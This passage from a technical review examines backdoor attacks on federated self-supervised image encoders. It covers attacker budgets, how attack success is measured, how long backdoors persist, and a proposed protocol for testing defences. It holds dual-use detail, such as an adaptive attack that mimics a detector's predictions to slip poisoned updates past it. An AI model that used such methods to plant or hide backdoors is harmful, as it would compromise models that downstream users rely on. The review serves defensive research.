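| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |

The same share of malicious clients can cost an attacker $250 or $20,000, and adding a single compromised client to the cheaper attack closes most of the gap in damage between the two. Fake clients may be even easier to supply with suitable data in FSSL. Mozaffari and colleagues trained their generative model separately for each label, but an attacker in FSSL needs only unlabelled images that resemble the clients' data, and public photographs may be enough. Whether a 20% malicious share is realistic therefore depends largely on how hard it is to register a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that large providers already block mass registration, and argue that a provider who cannot should fix that first.

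The realistic share of malicious clients also depends on the size of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, with thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, from cross-silo learning, in which up to a hundred organisations such as banks or hospitals all take part in every round. They consider model poisoning unlikely in cross-silo learning, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But if even one of five hospitals training an encoder together is compromised, 20% of the clients are malicious, the same share as in the HPE test. The 25-client tests are harder to classify, because they have as many clients as a cross-silo system, but the server draws a random subset in each round, as it would with phones.

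Later researchers have adopted parts of this critique. *BadSampler* (2024) tests its attack on labelled federated learning only within practical ranges of this kind. Chen and colleagues chose a milder standard, with 1% to 10% malicious clients, ten of 100 clients selected at random, no enlarged updates and no defence. Under these conditions, several attacks on labelled learning that had looked strong became unstable or reduced clean accuracy. However, the setting also had uneven data, slower devices and unreliable connections, so the smaller budget is only one possible reason the attacks were weaker.

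Chen and colleagues overstate how much random selection hinders an attacker. They calculate that when a tenth of clients are drawn each round, an attacker has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five rounds in a row, which they call almost impossible. That figure is correct for a single client. But if the attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, which their own standard allows, at least one of them is drawn in 67% of rounds. The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is 13%, so random selection makes attacks irregular but doesn't keep such an attacker out for long.

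Most deployed systems also have less protection than those in the tests. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed list a defence against poisoned updates, in each case Krum, a related rule called Bulyan, or both. The undefended curve applies to the other platforms.

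## Checking the backdoor in the classifiers built afterwards

A backdoored encoder does no harm until a classifier built on it mislabels a triggered image. The server that ran the training may never see that classifier. It can count the clients it dropped or scan the encoder for a trigger, but it cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), because only the attacker knows the trigger and the target class. An experimenter who stages the attack knows both, so can check whether a defence that seems to work from the server's side also protects the people who use the encoder.

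A close match between triggered images and the reference image does not settle this. A linear classifier assigns every embedding near that of the reference image, *z<sub>r</sub>*, to the target class *t*, provided that it labels the reference image correctly. How near the embedding has to be depends on the distance from *z<sub>r</sub>* to the closest class boundary:

$$\rho=\min_{c\neq t}\frac{(w_t-w_c)\cdot z_r+b_t-b_c}{\lVert w_t-w_c\rVert}$$

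Two embeddings of length one with cosine similarity *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart, so a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32. If all triggered images are that close to the reference image, a classifier with *ρ* = 0.4 puts them all in the target class, while one with *ρ* = 0.1 may put many in other classes. The same encoder can therefore have a high ASR in one task and a low ASR in another.

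### The type of classifier and the number of labels

Qian and colleagues track accuracy and ASR during training with a nearest-neighbour check, which labels an image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar embeddings. The check needs no training, so they can run it after any round. For BADFSS, Zhang and colleagues froze the finished encoder and trained a linear classifier on it for 100 epochs. For IPBA, Wang and colleagues apparently used a two-layer network, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. It is unclear which type of classifier produced the HPE figures. Wang and colleagues mention a two-layer "predictor", but this may be part of the contrastive training, because Zhang and colleagues use the same phrase for BADFSS, whose downstream classifier is linear.

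These classifiers can label the same triggered images differently. Suppose the attacker picked an unusual reference image, such as a white truck whose embedding lies among those of aeroplanes. If the embeddings of the triggered images cluster around it, a nearest-neighbour check will label them aeroplanes, while a linear classifier may still label them trucks. No published study appears to compare the three types of classifier on one backdoored federated encoder, although this would take little computing time once the encoder exists.

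The number of labels used to train the classifier also affects the ASR. Zhang and colleagues trained their linear classifiers with labels for either 1% or 10% of the images. They tested five attacks on four datasets, and using 10% lowered the ASR in 18 of the 20 cases. The average drop over all 20 was 4.6 percentage points. For BADFSS on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.64% to 96.05%. For Saha and colleagues' data poisoning on CIFAR-100, it fell from 41.20% to 29.28%. Extra labels probably help because the classifier can learn the boundaries of the target class more precisely. In the HPE test on CIFAR-10, the ASRs with six defences were all within 6.0 points of one another. The average 4.6-point drop is large by comparison, so researchers should not compare defences across papers that used different numbers of labels.

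Zhang and colleagues also kept poisoned images out of the labelled set. Otherwise, the classifier itself could learn about the trigger. Triggered images would strengthen the backdoor if they all showed the target class, and could weaken it if they showed other classes with correct labels.

### Encoders used for a new task

Many users will apply an encoder to images unlike those it was trained on. The table gives the ASR in such cases, without any defence. The second column gives the original results for Qian and colleagues' attack, and the third gives the results when Wang and colleagues ran the same attack for comparison with HPE. The ADCA results come from Wang and colleagues' main test.

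| Encoder trained on → classifier for | Qian and colleagues' attack | Same attack in the HPE test | ADCA | IPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 99.37% | 95.75% | 96.57% | 96.11% |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 98.12% | 91.35% | 96.11% | 93.68% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 96.87% | 88.34% | 94.93% | 99.94% |
| STL-10 → GTSRB | 81.66% | 77.93% | 85.56% | 97.41% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 99.15% | 84.32% | 95.27% | – |
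| CIFAR-100 → GTSRB | 99.97% | 89.37% | 91.78% | – |

HPE exceeded 91% on all eight combinations that Wang and colleagues tried, including 99.41% from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and 91.83% from ImageNet-100 to GTSRB.

In three of the four columns, the lowest value is for encoders trained on STL-10 and used for traffic signs. In Qian and colleagues' test, the clean encoder was also less accurate here (69%) than those trained on CIFAR-10 (76%) and CIFAR-100 (77%). If an encoder represents signs poorly, different signs have similar embeddings, which leaves less room around the reference image. But low accuracy does not always weaken an attack. With IPBA, an encoder trained on STL-10 reached an ASR of 99.53% on SVHN house numbers, although the clean encoder's accuracy was only 56.47%.

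A backdoor can succeed more often on other tasks than on the dataset used to train the encoder. Qian and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 75.25% when both the encoder and the classifier used CIFAR-100, but above 99% when the classifier was for CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. The number of classes may explain this, because 100 classes leave less space around each reference image than 10 or 43. But the attacks also had different targets, and the ASR on CIFAR-100 fluctuated from round to round.

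Some of these figures may be off by several points. For the CIFAR-10 encoder in the IPBA test, clean accuracy on SVHN was 63.52% without the attack and 71.03% with it. There is no obvious reason why the attack would improve accuracy, so the two runs may have differed in some other way.

The choice of image size can also affect the result. Both Qian and colleagues' experiments and the HPE test used STL-10 photographs shrunk from 96 × 96 pixels to 32 × 32. A 3 × 3 patch covers nine pixels if it is added after shrinking, but only about one if it is added to the original photograph. A real attacker usually has to add the trigger before the user's software resizes the picture, so adding it afterwards favours the attack.

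### Defences across several tasks

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the ASR of a defended FSSL encoder on several downstream datasets. EmInspector's original defence results all come from classifiers for the dataset the encoder was trained on, and the HPE and ADCA defence tables give only one result per training dataset.

The closest thing to this check is the IPBA test of Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which covers six combinations of training and downstream data. It reports detection scores but no attack success rate after a defence has acted. It also seems to use a different encoder for each combination, rather than two encoders with three classifiers each. DECREE scans only the encoder, so its score should not depend on the classifier. Yet for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.26 with STL-10, 0.37 with GTSRB and 0.19 with SVHN. The attacker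 probably planted a separate backdoor for each task.

Testing on several tasks matters most for defences that work only partly. If a server excludes every malicious update, the encoder contains no backdoor to find on any task. If it excludes half of them, the encoder may move triggered images only part of the way towards the reference image. Suppose they all lie 0.5 away from it. A classifier with *ρ* = 0.6 would put all of them in the target class, and one with *ρ* = 0.2 might put few of them there. An ASR near 50%, such as ADCA's with EmInspector, could therefore be much higher or lower for another classifier. When an attack has several targets, as BAGEL does, the server may also exclude the client that attacks one task and miss the client that attacks another.

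### When the new task has no such class

If the attacker's target class is trucks, a traffic-sign dataset has no matching class. The linear classifier must still assign a sign to every image, and if all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, it will probably assign them all the same sign. The backdoor then works as reliably as before, but the attacker did not choose which sign it produces. If the classifier labels every triggered image "keep right" and the experimenter counts only "priority road", the measured ASR is zero.

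Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a target for each dataset: trucks for CIFAR-10, aeroplanes for STL-10, camels for CIFAR-100 and the priority road sign for GTSRB. Their high ASR on GTSRB therefore seems to apply to an attacker who knew or guessed that someone would use the encoder for traffic signs and had a picture of the right sign. It provides no evidence about an attacker who aimed at trucks without a particular later task in mind.

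The HPE description is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the downstream task and takes images of the target class from its own training data. CIFAR-10 contains no traffic signs, and they do not explain how they set the target class for GTSRB. This problem does not arise in tests that move between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, because these datasets share nine of their ten classes, including trucks and aeroplanes.

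When the new task lacks the target class, an experimenter can instead report the share of triggered images that fall into the most common predicted class:

$$M=\max_c\ \Pr\big[\text{the classifier assigns } x\oplus e \text{ to class } c\big]$$

Repeating the calculation with a clean encoder gives a baseline. Picking the most common class after seeing the predictions raises the figure even without a backdoor, so a baseline for a class fixed in advance would be too low. Accuracy on triggered images is also useful because it falls whichever wrong class the classifier assigns them to.

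Even if the target class exists, the choice of reference image can determine the outcome. If a perfect attack gives every triggered image exactly the embedding of the reference image, the ASR is 100% when the classifier labels the reference image correctly and 0% when it does not. If the classifier recognises 70% of trucks and the attacker picks a truck at random, the expected ASR is 70%, although each run gives either 100% or 0%. A careful attacker would choose a typical truck, or test several with its own classifier. A result from one well-chosen image is weak evidence of how other images would do, so experimenters need to repeat the test with several.

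### How much of the ASR comes from the backdoor

To correct for the ASR that even a clean encoder has, suppose that a backdoor captures a share *q* of all triggered images and that the rest behave as they would with a clean encoder, whose ASR is *A*<sub>0</sub>. The measured rate is then *A* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*A*<sub>0</sub>. Solving for *q* gives the excess ASR:

$$q=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

The correction barely changes a high ASR. Qian and colleagues' 98.12% on GTSRB, with a clean value of 4.79%, becomes 98.0%. The correction makes a much larger difference when a defence has lowered the ASR. The table applies the formula to EmInspector's results in its original test, which used a shared trigger, and in the ADCA test. It gives two values for ADCA because the clean ASR depended on how unevenly the clients' data were distributed, and Wang and colleagues do not say which distribution they used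 with the defence.

| Test and training dataset | Clean ASR | ASR with EmInspector | Excess ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, CIFAR-10 | 13.03% | 17.71% | 5.4% |
| Original, STL-10 | 8.76% | 8.78% | 0.0% |
| Original, CIFAR-100 | 0.75% | 0.21% | −0.5% |
| ADCA, CIFAR-10 | 2.16% or 10.62% | 51.36% | 50.3% or 45.6% |
| ADCA, STL-10 | 3.62% or 11.34% | 50.43% | 48.6% or 44.1% |
| ADCA, CIFAR-100 | 3.17% or 12.97% | 45.36% | 43.6% or 37.2% |

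The clean ASR for CIFAR-100 differs so much between the tests because the tasks differ. Qian and colleagues' classifier had a hundred classes, while the ADCA figures match those for a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier. An ASR of 12% may therefore mean there is no backdoor in a ten-class classifier, but it would be a clear warning in a hundred-class one.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count images that already belong to the target class. For example, a classifier might have 70% accuracy on ten equally common classes, with its errors spread evenly. If the trigger has no effect, the classifier puts 10% of all images in the target class, but only 3.3% of the images from the other nine classes. Two laboratories could therefore report different figures for the same encoder.

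*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure called Flip-ASR. It excludes images of the target class and counts a success only if adding the trigger changes the classifier's prediction to the target class. The two measures can differ greatly in a two-class task. On tissue images with and without tumours, an older attack had an ordinary ASR of 57.02% but a Flip-ASR of 1.89%. Excess ASR is less reliable in such a task because it depends heavily on the clean baseline. For an ASR of 57.02%, it would be 14% with a baseline of 50% but 2% with a baseline of 56%. Flip-ASR also needs a clean comparison, since a patch that hides part of an image can change a prediction without any backdoor.

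Some published baselines need to be remeasured before anyone uses them this way, because four clean ASR figures in the HPE test also appear in Qian and colleagues' results, under different conditions.

| Clean ASR | Conditions in Qian and colleagues' test | Conditions in the HPE test |
|---|---|---|
| 10.70% | Trained on CIFAR-10, classifier for STL-10 | Trained on CIFAR-10, mildly uneven data |
| 4.79% | Trained on CIFAR-10, classifier for GTSRB | Trained on CIFAR-10, strongly uneven data |
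| 6.36% | Trained on STL-10, classifier for GTSRB | Trained on STL-10, strongly uneven data |
| 11.72% | Trained on CIFAR-100, classifier for CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet-100, mildly uneven data |

If a defence lowered the ASR to 15%, the excess would be 10.7% with a baseline of 4.79% and 4.8% with a baseline of 10.70%.

### After the attackers leave

Users may receive an encoder long after an attack has ended. To see how long backdoors last, Wang and colleagues removed the malicious clients from the HPE test and continued training with the honest ones.

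| Honest rounds after the attack | ASR, Qian and colleagues' attack | ASR, HPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.75% | 99.41% |
| 50 | 82.92% | 98.32% |
| 100 | 58.72% | 96.13% |

The middle figure for the older attack may be a misprint. Wang and colleagues also state that the attack kept 93.91% of its peak after 50 rounds, which would be an ASR of 89.92%. The figure after 100 rounds matches the percentage they give.

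HPE lasted longer, but part of its advantage comes from its higher starting ASR, because near 100% the ASR changes little even when the backdoor weakens. Log-odds, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), show this weakening more clearly. Over 100 rounds, the log-odds fell by 2.76 for the older attack (from 3.11 to 0.35) and by 1.91 for HPE (from 5.13 to 3.21). If HPE's log-odds had also fallen by 2.76, its ASR would still have been about 91%. This comparison assumes that log-odds are a fair measure of a backdoor's strength, which nobody has tested here.

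Zhang and colleagues tested a related case, in which the BADFSS attacker takes part only in some rounds. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 96.05% with an attack in every round, 87.27% with one in every fourth round and 72.84% with one in every sixteenth, or about six attacks in 100 rounds. When the attacker enlarged its updates, the last figure rose to 85.35%. Honest training between attacks therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it, although the result also depends on how soon after an attack the researchers measured it.

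Given these results, a defence that only weakens an attack may be enough if many honest rounds follow, but it offers less protection if the operator releases the encoder straight after the attack. Most tests of defences in FSSL do not measure the ASR after the last attack round, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

### When users fine-tune the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters, so it can move triggered images away from the target class. Whether it does depends on the attack and on how much the encoder changes. Jin and colleagues cite Latent Backdoor, an older attack that relies on some layers staying frozen. Its ASR falls from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes all layers.

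Other backdoors survive brief fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted one in a version of CLIP, a large encoder trained on images and text. After they fine-tuned the encoder on 30,000 clean photographs for three epochs, the average ASR was still 94.17%. This is light training for such a large model, so the result does not show that the backdoor would survive longer fine-tuning.

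Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker can release an encoder whose backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the whole network on clean data. Several standard defences did not reliably remove the backdoor, and some that seemed to work failed after further clean fine-tuning. An ASR measured with a frozen encoder can therefore understate the risk to users who fine-tune, though it may also overstate it.

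None of these three results comes from federated training. Jin and colleagues' attacker controls the entire encoder before release and has labelled images similar to the user's, while an attacker in FSSL controls only some of the updates that the server averages. A dormant backdoor would have to survive that averaging as well as the user's fine-tuning, and no published work appears to have tested whether it can. Researchers could start by fine-tuning the backdoored encoders they already have, using different numbers of labelled images and epochs, and measuring the ASR after each run.

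## Lessons from audits of defence testing, and a protocol

Tests of backdoor defences have many of the same weaknesses in ordinary labelled training as in FSSL. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) recorded how defences were tested in 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, all but two of them from nine leading security or AI conferences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Published source code | About 80% |
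| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Tested on the full ImageNet | About 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | 58% |
| Reported the attack success rate (ASR) | 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Reported clean accuracy | 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Reported how long the defence takes to run | About 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | 5% (nine papers) |

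The audit's introduction states that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, which is inconsistent with the audit's own count of 58%. The introduction and conclusion also differ on whether 73% of papers used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, or used them among other datasets.

The low reporting rates for clean accuracy are the most worrying, because a defence that changes training can lower the ASR simply by ruining the classifier. Some defences only detect backdoors and leave the classifier unchanged, so their designers may have had no accuracy to report.

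Abad and colleagues saw this happen when they tested 15 of the defences themselves, using five attacks, three datasets and four networks. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. On CIFAR-100 with 1% of images poisoned, the defence AIBD had an average ASR of 0.1% but a clean accuracy of only 2.9%. Even without any poisoned images, its clean accuracy was only 3.6%.

Some of these failures may be due to the settings. Metasift, which acts before training, had a clean accuracy of 12.6% on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with an accuracy of about 71% and an ASR below 1%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that they probably underestimated several of them. Default settings are even less fair as a test in FSSL, because the designers of most transferred defences chose them for labelled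 training.

The lesson that applies most directly to FSSL is that defence tests need repeated runs. Abad and colleagues ran a BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Most defence results in FSSL come from a single run, so a gap of a few percentage points between two defences may be due to chance.

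Other findings do not carry over to FSSL. Abad and colleagues criticise researchers for testing mostly against attackers who falsify labels, which FSSL does not have. They also found that four of the 12 defences with figures for both rates had a lower ASR on CIFAR-100 when 20% of images were poisoned than when 0.5% were. Heavy poisoning may make an attack easier to catch, but part of the drop could come from the exclusion of Narcissus, one of the five attacks, from the averages for higher rates. Narcissus evades many defences, and it cannot reach those rates because it poisons only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100.

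### What audits of federated learning add

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences in federated learning and identified six pitfalls, only some of which are common in FSSL.

| Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers | Relevance to FSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little harm, such as MNIST | About 30% | Low, since most tests use CIFAR-10 or harder datasets |
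| Evenly distributed data | About 50% | Moderate, since many tests also include non-IID data |
| Algorithms that learn slowly | About 40% | Low, since FedAvg is standard |
| No test with very many clients | 76% | High, since most tests have 5 to 25 clients |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | High, since few tests include an adaptive attacker |
| No separate results for individual clients | 96% | High in another form, since most defence tests use one downstream task |

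Khan and colleagues tested three defences against attackers who try to lower accuracy on all inputs, so their figures do not apply to backdoors. Their explanation for the third pitfall does not apply well either. They argue that a model that learns quickly leaves attackers less time to do damage. In several FSSL tests the attack starts on a nearly trained encoder, so faster learning beforehand would not shorten the attack.

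Their test of FLDetector is more useful. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where clients' data vary more. The defence also needs a continuous history for each client, which the server would not have in FSSL tests that draw ten of 25 clients per round.

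Khan and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack in which the malicious client makes the same prediction as the server, adds a small harmful change and sends the result. The server missed malicious clients in all but one of the combinations of dataset, algorithm and share of malicious clients that they tried. Researchers could attack other defences in the same way, by computing the defence's score and keeping the malicious update within the normal range.

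### What benchmarks of federated learning add

Two benchmarks each let researchers compare many federated defences in one framework. *BackFed* covers 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, which covers 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences under three federated algorithms. Neither benchmark appears to include contrastive training, but both come with code, so adding a contrastive client to one would probably be easier than building a new framework.

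*BackFed* documents several errors in published code. Most attack implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, but a real attacker has to add it before. One attack, A3FL, used pixel values outside the possible range and became much weaker once the benchmark's developers corrected this. The code for 3DFed contained a mistake that made DeepSight worse at detecting malicious updates. Qian and colleagues borrowed the settings for three defences from 3DFed. Their results are unaffected because they did not test DeepSight, but the mistake shows that borrowed baselines need checking.

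The benchmark also provides evidence on whether defences can help an attacker. The table gives results for a fixed trigger when 10% of clients are malicious and participate at random. The third column shows how many rounds the ASR stayed above 50% after the attack.

| Server's rule | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Rounds above 50% after the attack, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% |
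| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 | 85.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 | 98.3% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | – | – |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 | 0.2% |

Trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME all had a higher ASR than plain averaging, as did most transferred defences in Qian and colleagues' tests. The models tested with these three defences were trained with labels, so the lack of labels in FSSL isn't needed to explain such a rise.

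For FLAME, the detection figures suggest a cause. Only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of malicious updates. In rounds with at least one attacker, an average of 1.49 of the ten clients are malicious, so if FLAME had rejected clients at random, about 15% of the rejected updates would have been malicious. Instead, it rejected an average of about 0.115 × 1.49 = 0.17 malicious clients and four honest ones per such round. This raised the attackers' share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%.

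The server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the global model, could be another cause. *BackFed* shows that a higher rate strengthens a backdoor during an attack but makes it fade faster afterwards. In the table, backdoors likewise have a higher ASR but a much shorter life under trimmed mean and FoolsGold. The developers set the rate to 0.1 for defences that have one, and the others may have run at a higher rate. If so, part of the difference comes from the rate, not the defence.

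Krum's success in *BackFed* is also hard to compare with its failure in FSSL, where the ASR reached 100% on CIFAR-10. The *BackFed* attackers made up half as large a share of clients as the FSSL attackers, poisoned about a third of each batch, and did not use a loss term to keep their models close to the global encoder. When all malicious clients sent enlarged updates in a single round, the ASR against Krum on CIFAR-10 was 75.8%, even with labels.

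The benchmark assumes, for privacy reasons, that the server has no clean data, which excludes FLTrust and FLARE. This is too strict for FSSL, where the server's images need no labels and could be public photographs, such as the traffic signs Qian and colleagues used when they ran EmInspector.

### A protocol for testing defences

The following steps combine these lessons with the problems in existing FSSL tests. Each step prevents a particular error.

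1. Before the first run, fix the attack budgets, the downstream classifiers and the rounds in which to measure the ASR. Otherwise, researchers can choose a favourable moment afterwards, perhaps without meaning to. *BackFed* averages the last 30 of 300 attack rounds. In their July 2026 study of labelled classifiers, Zhang and colleagues instead used the ASR from the round with the highest clean accuracy, which depends on a single round.

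2. Reproduce a published success for each defence. For EmInspector, this could be the original attack with 25 clients. If the defence fails there too, the implementation may be faulty, and a later failure against a new attack would say little about either the attack or the defence.

3. Run every attack without a defence and every defence without an attack. Use the same starting encoder, server learning rate and list of participating clients as in the main test. The first control shows whether a low ASR is due to the defence or to a weak attack, and the second gives the baseline ASR. If the trigger itself is trained, use the trained trigger for the baseline. In *BackFed*, the trained trigger of an attack called IBA had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned the model at all.

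4. Give each defence the same number of trial settings, and choose among them using an attack that is not part of the test. A reasonable rule is to pick the setting with the lowest ASR among those that cost at most one percentage point of clean accuracy. This takes away the advantage that designers have when they tune their own defence and leave the others at their defaults. Using a separate attack also prevents them from fitting the defence to the attack in the test.

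5. Report how many honest clients the server drops, with and without an attack, and how much clean accuracy the defence costs. Also report whether the dropped clients hold unusual data. A low ASR could otherwise hide a useless encoder or the repeated exclusion of the same honest clients. *BackFed* measures the cost by training a model from scratch with the defence and no attack, which reveals harm that a short test on a finished model could miss.

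6. Include an adaptive attacker and state what that attacker knows, such as the server's rule, its threshold, its inspection images or the honest updates. First check that the adapted attack works without a defence. Qian and colleagues' attackers with different loss functions failed this check, so their low ASR was not evidence for EmInspector.

7. Repeat each test with different random seeds and report an interval. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual 95% interval is *m* ± *t s*/√*n*, where *t* depends on *n*. It extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. More test images cannot replace more runs. With 9,000 triggered images, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, but a second training run may differ by far more. If the ASR is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can extend beyond these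 limits, so it is better to show every run as well.

8. Publish the code, all settings and a log of which clients took part and which ones the server dropped in each round. Such logs would have helped to explain the 51% ASR for ADCA with EmInspector.

The seventh step has to cover all the defences. Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 tests ten times, but only for their own defence, which kept the ASR close to zero. The ASR varied by no more than 0.5 percentage points across those runs, but it could vary much more for a defence that stops an attack in some runs and fails in others.

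### Separating the effect of missing labels

The protocol makes tests fairer, but it does not show whether a defence fails in FSSL because labels are missing. Testing this requires a paired experiment, in which the same clients train the same network on the same images twice, once with labels and once with a contrastive objective. Both runs should also use the same image alterations, the same number of rounds and the same clients in each round. After each run, the researchers discard everything above the encoder, freeze the encoder and train the same type of downstream classifier on its output.

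Some differences between the two versions are unavoidable. Clients that train with labels also have an output layer, which for ten classes adds 5,130 parameters to ResNet-18's 11 million. The server should ignore this layer at first, so that each defence works only on encoders. An extra labelled run in which FoolsGold can use the output layer would then show how much FoolsGold depends on that layer. A learning rate that suits one objective may also be poor for the other, so researchers should choose a rate for each in runs without an attack. They should record the lengths of honest updates and the angles between them, because many defences compare these.

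The attack is a bigger problem. If each version uses its natural attack, which targets a label in one and a reference image's embedding in the other, both the objective and the attack change, so we cannot tell which of them affected the result.

Researchers can solve this by running both attacks under both objectives. To use the label attack in contrastive training, a malicious client labels its own images, adds a temporary output layer, trains the network to misclassify triggered images and sends only the encoder. To use the embedding attack in labelled training, the client applies the losses *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> to the encoder and leaves the output layer unchanged.

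The table shows invented results for one defence. Assume that every combination has an ASR of 95% without it.

| Attack | ASR after training with labels | ASR after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Label attack | 20% | 30% |
| Embedding attack | 80% | 90% |

Comparing only the two natural attacks would give an ASR of 20% with labels and 90% without, which looks like a 70-point effect of removing labels. In the full table, removing labels adds only 10 points, whichever attack is used, and changing the attack adds 60. If the embedding attack had an ASR of 25% with labels and the other three figures stayed the same, the conclusion would instead be that the defence fails only when contrastive training is combined with the embedding attack.

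A third version could separate the effect of labels from that of the contrastive objective. Clients would train contrastively but treat two images of the same class as matching views, which would use labels without needing an output layer.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment in a federated setting. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* describes attacks on labelled and contrastive training in a single framework, TRL, and finds that the two kinds of attack differ in how the backdoor develops and in how features are distributed. But it does not appear to include federated training, where honest clients' updates also vary. Zhang and colleagues ran federated tests with and without a contrastive term, but their clients had labels in both cases.

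### What the experiment would cost

Suppose that researchers test five defences against three attacks (the label attack, the embedding attack and one adapted to each defence). With three budgets, two objectives and three seeds, this takes

$$5\times 3\times 3\times 2\times 3=270\ \text{training runs}$$

before any controls. With Qian and colleagues' settings, 400 clean rounds come before an attack of 30 rounds, and the clients process 200,000 images per round.

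The researchers do not need to repeat the 400 clean rounds for every run. They can train one clean encoder for each objective and seed, then start every run with that objective and seed from it. *BackFed* then runs each defence without an attack for 15% of the length of the original training, which would be 60 rounds here, because a defence can change how the model develops.

| Part of the experiment | Runs | Rounds |
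|---|---|---|
| Clean encoders | 6 | 2,400 |
| 60 rounds with each defence, and with none | 36 | 2,160 |
| Main test | 270 | 8,100 |
| Attacks without a defence | 126 | 3,780 |
| Defences without an attack, and neither | 36 | 1,080 |
| Tuning | 100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 574 | 26,520 |

So many attack runs have no defence because the adaptive attack has five versions, one for each defence, and each version needs its own control. Tuning assumes ten settings for each defence under each objective, with one attack and one seed. Each tuning run takes 90 rounds because each new setting also needs its own 60 rounds without an attack.

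If a graphics card processes 5,000 images per second, a round takes 40 seconds and the whole experiment about 12 days. This estimate excludes the time the defences need and the work of designing five adaptive attacks. Without shared clean encoders, all runs except the tuning runs would need 12 times as many rounds. But runs that share a starting encoder are not independent, so the 270 runs provide only three independent repeats of each comparison.

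A smaller version could use three defences, the label and embedding attacks, one budget, two objectives and five seeds, which makes 60 main runs. Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and EmInspector would be a good choice because they check for distant updates, similar updates and central embeddings respectively. With all controls and five trial settings per defence, this version needs 12,700 rounds, or about six days on the same card. Some of the compute saved goes to extra seeds, which halve the width of the intervals for the same standard deviation.

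The smaller version tests only one attacker budget, so it cannot show how much more budget an attacker would need to overcome a defence, or whether the defence would fail against a slightly stronger attacker. It also has no adaptive attacker, so a low ASR would apply only to attackers who ignore the defence. It would not test FLAME or FLTrust, and so would leave open whether FLTrust's trusted update becomes less reliable without labels.
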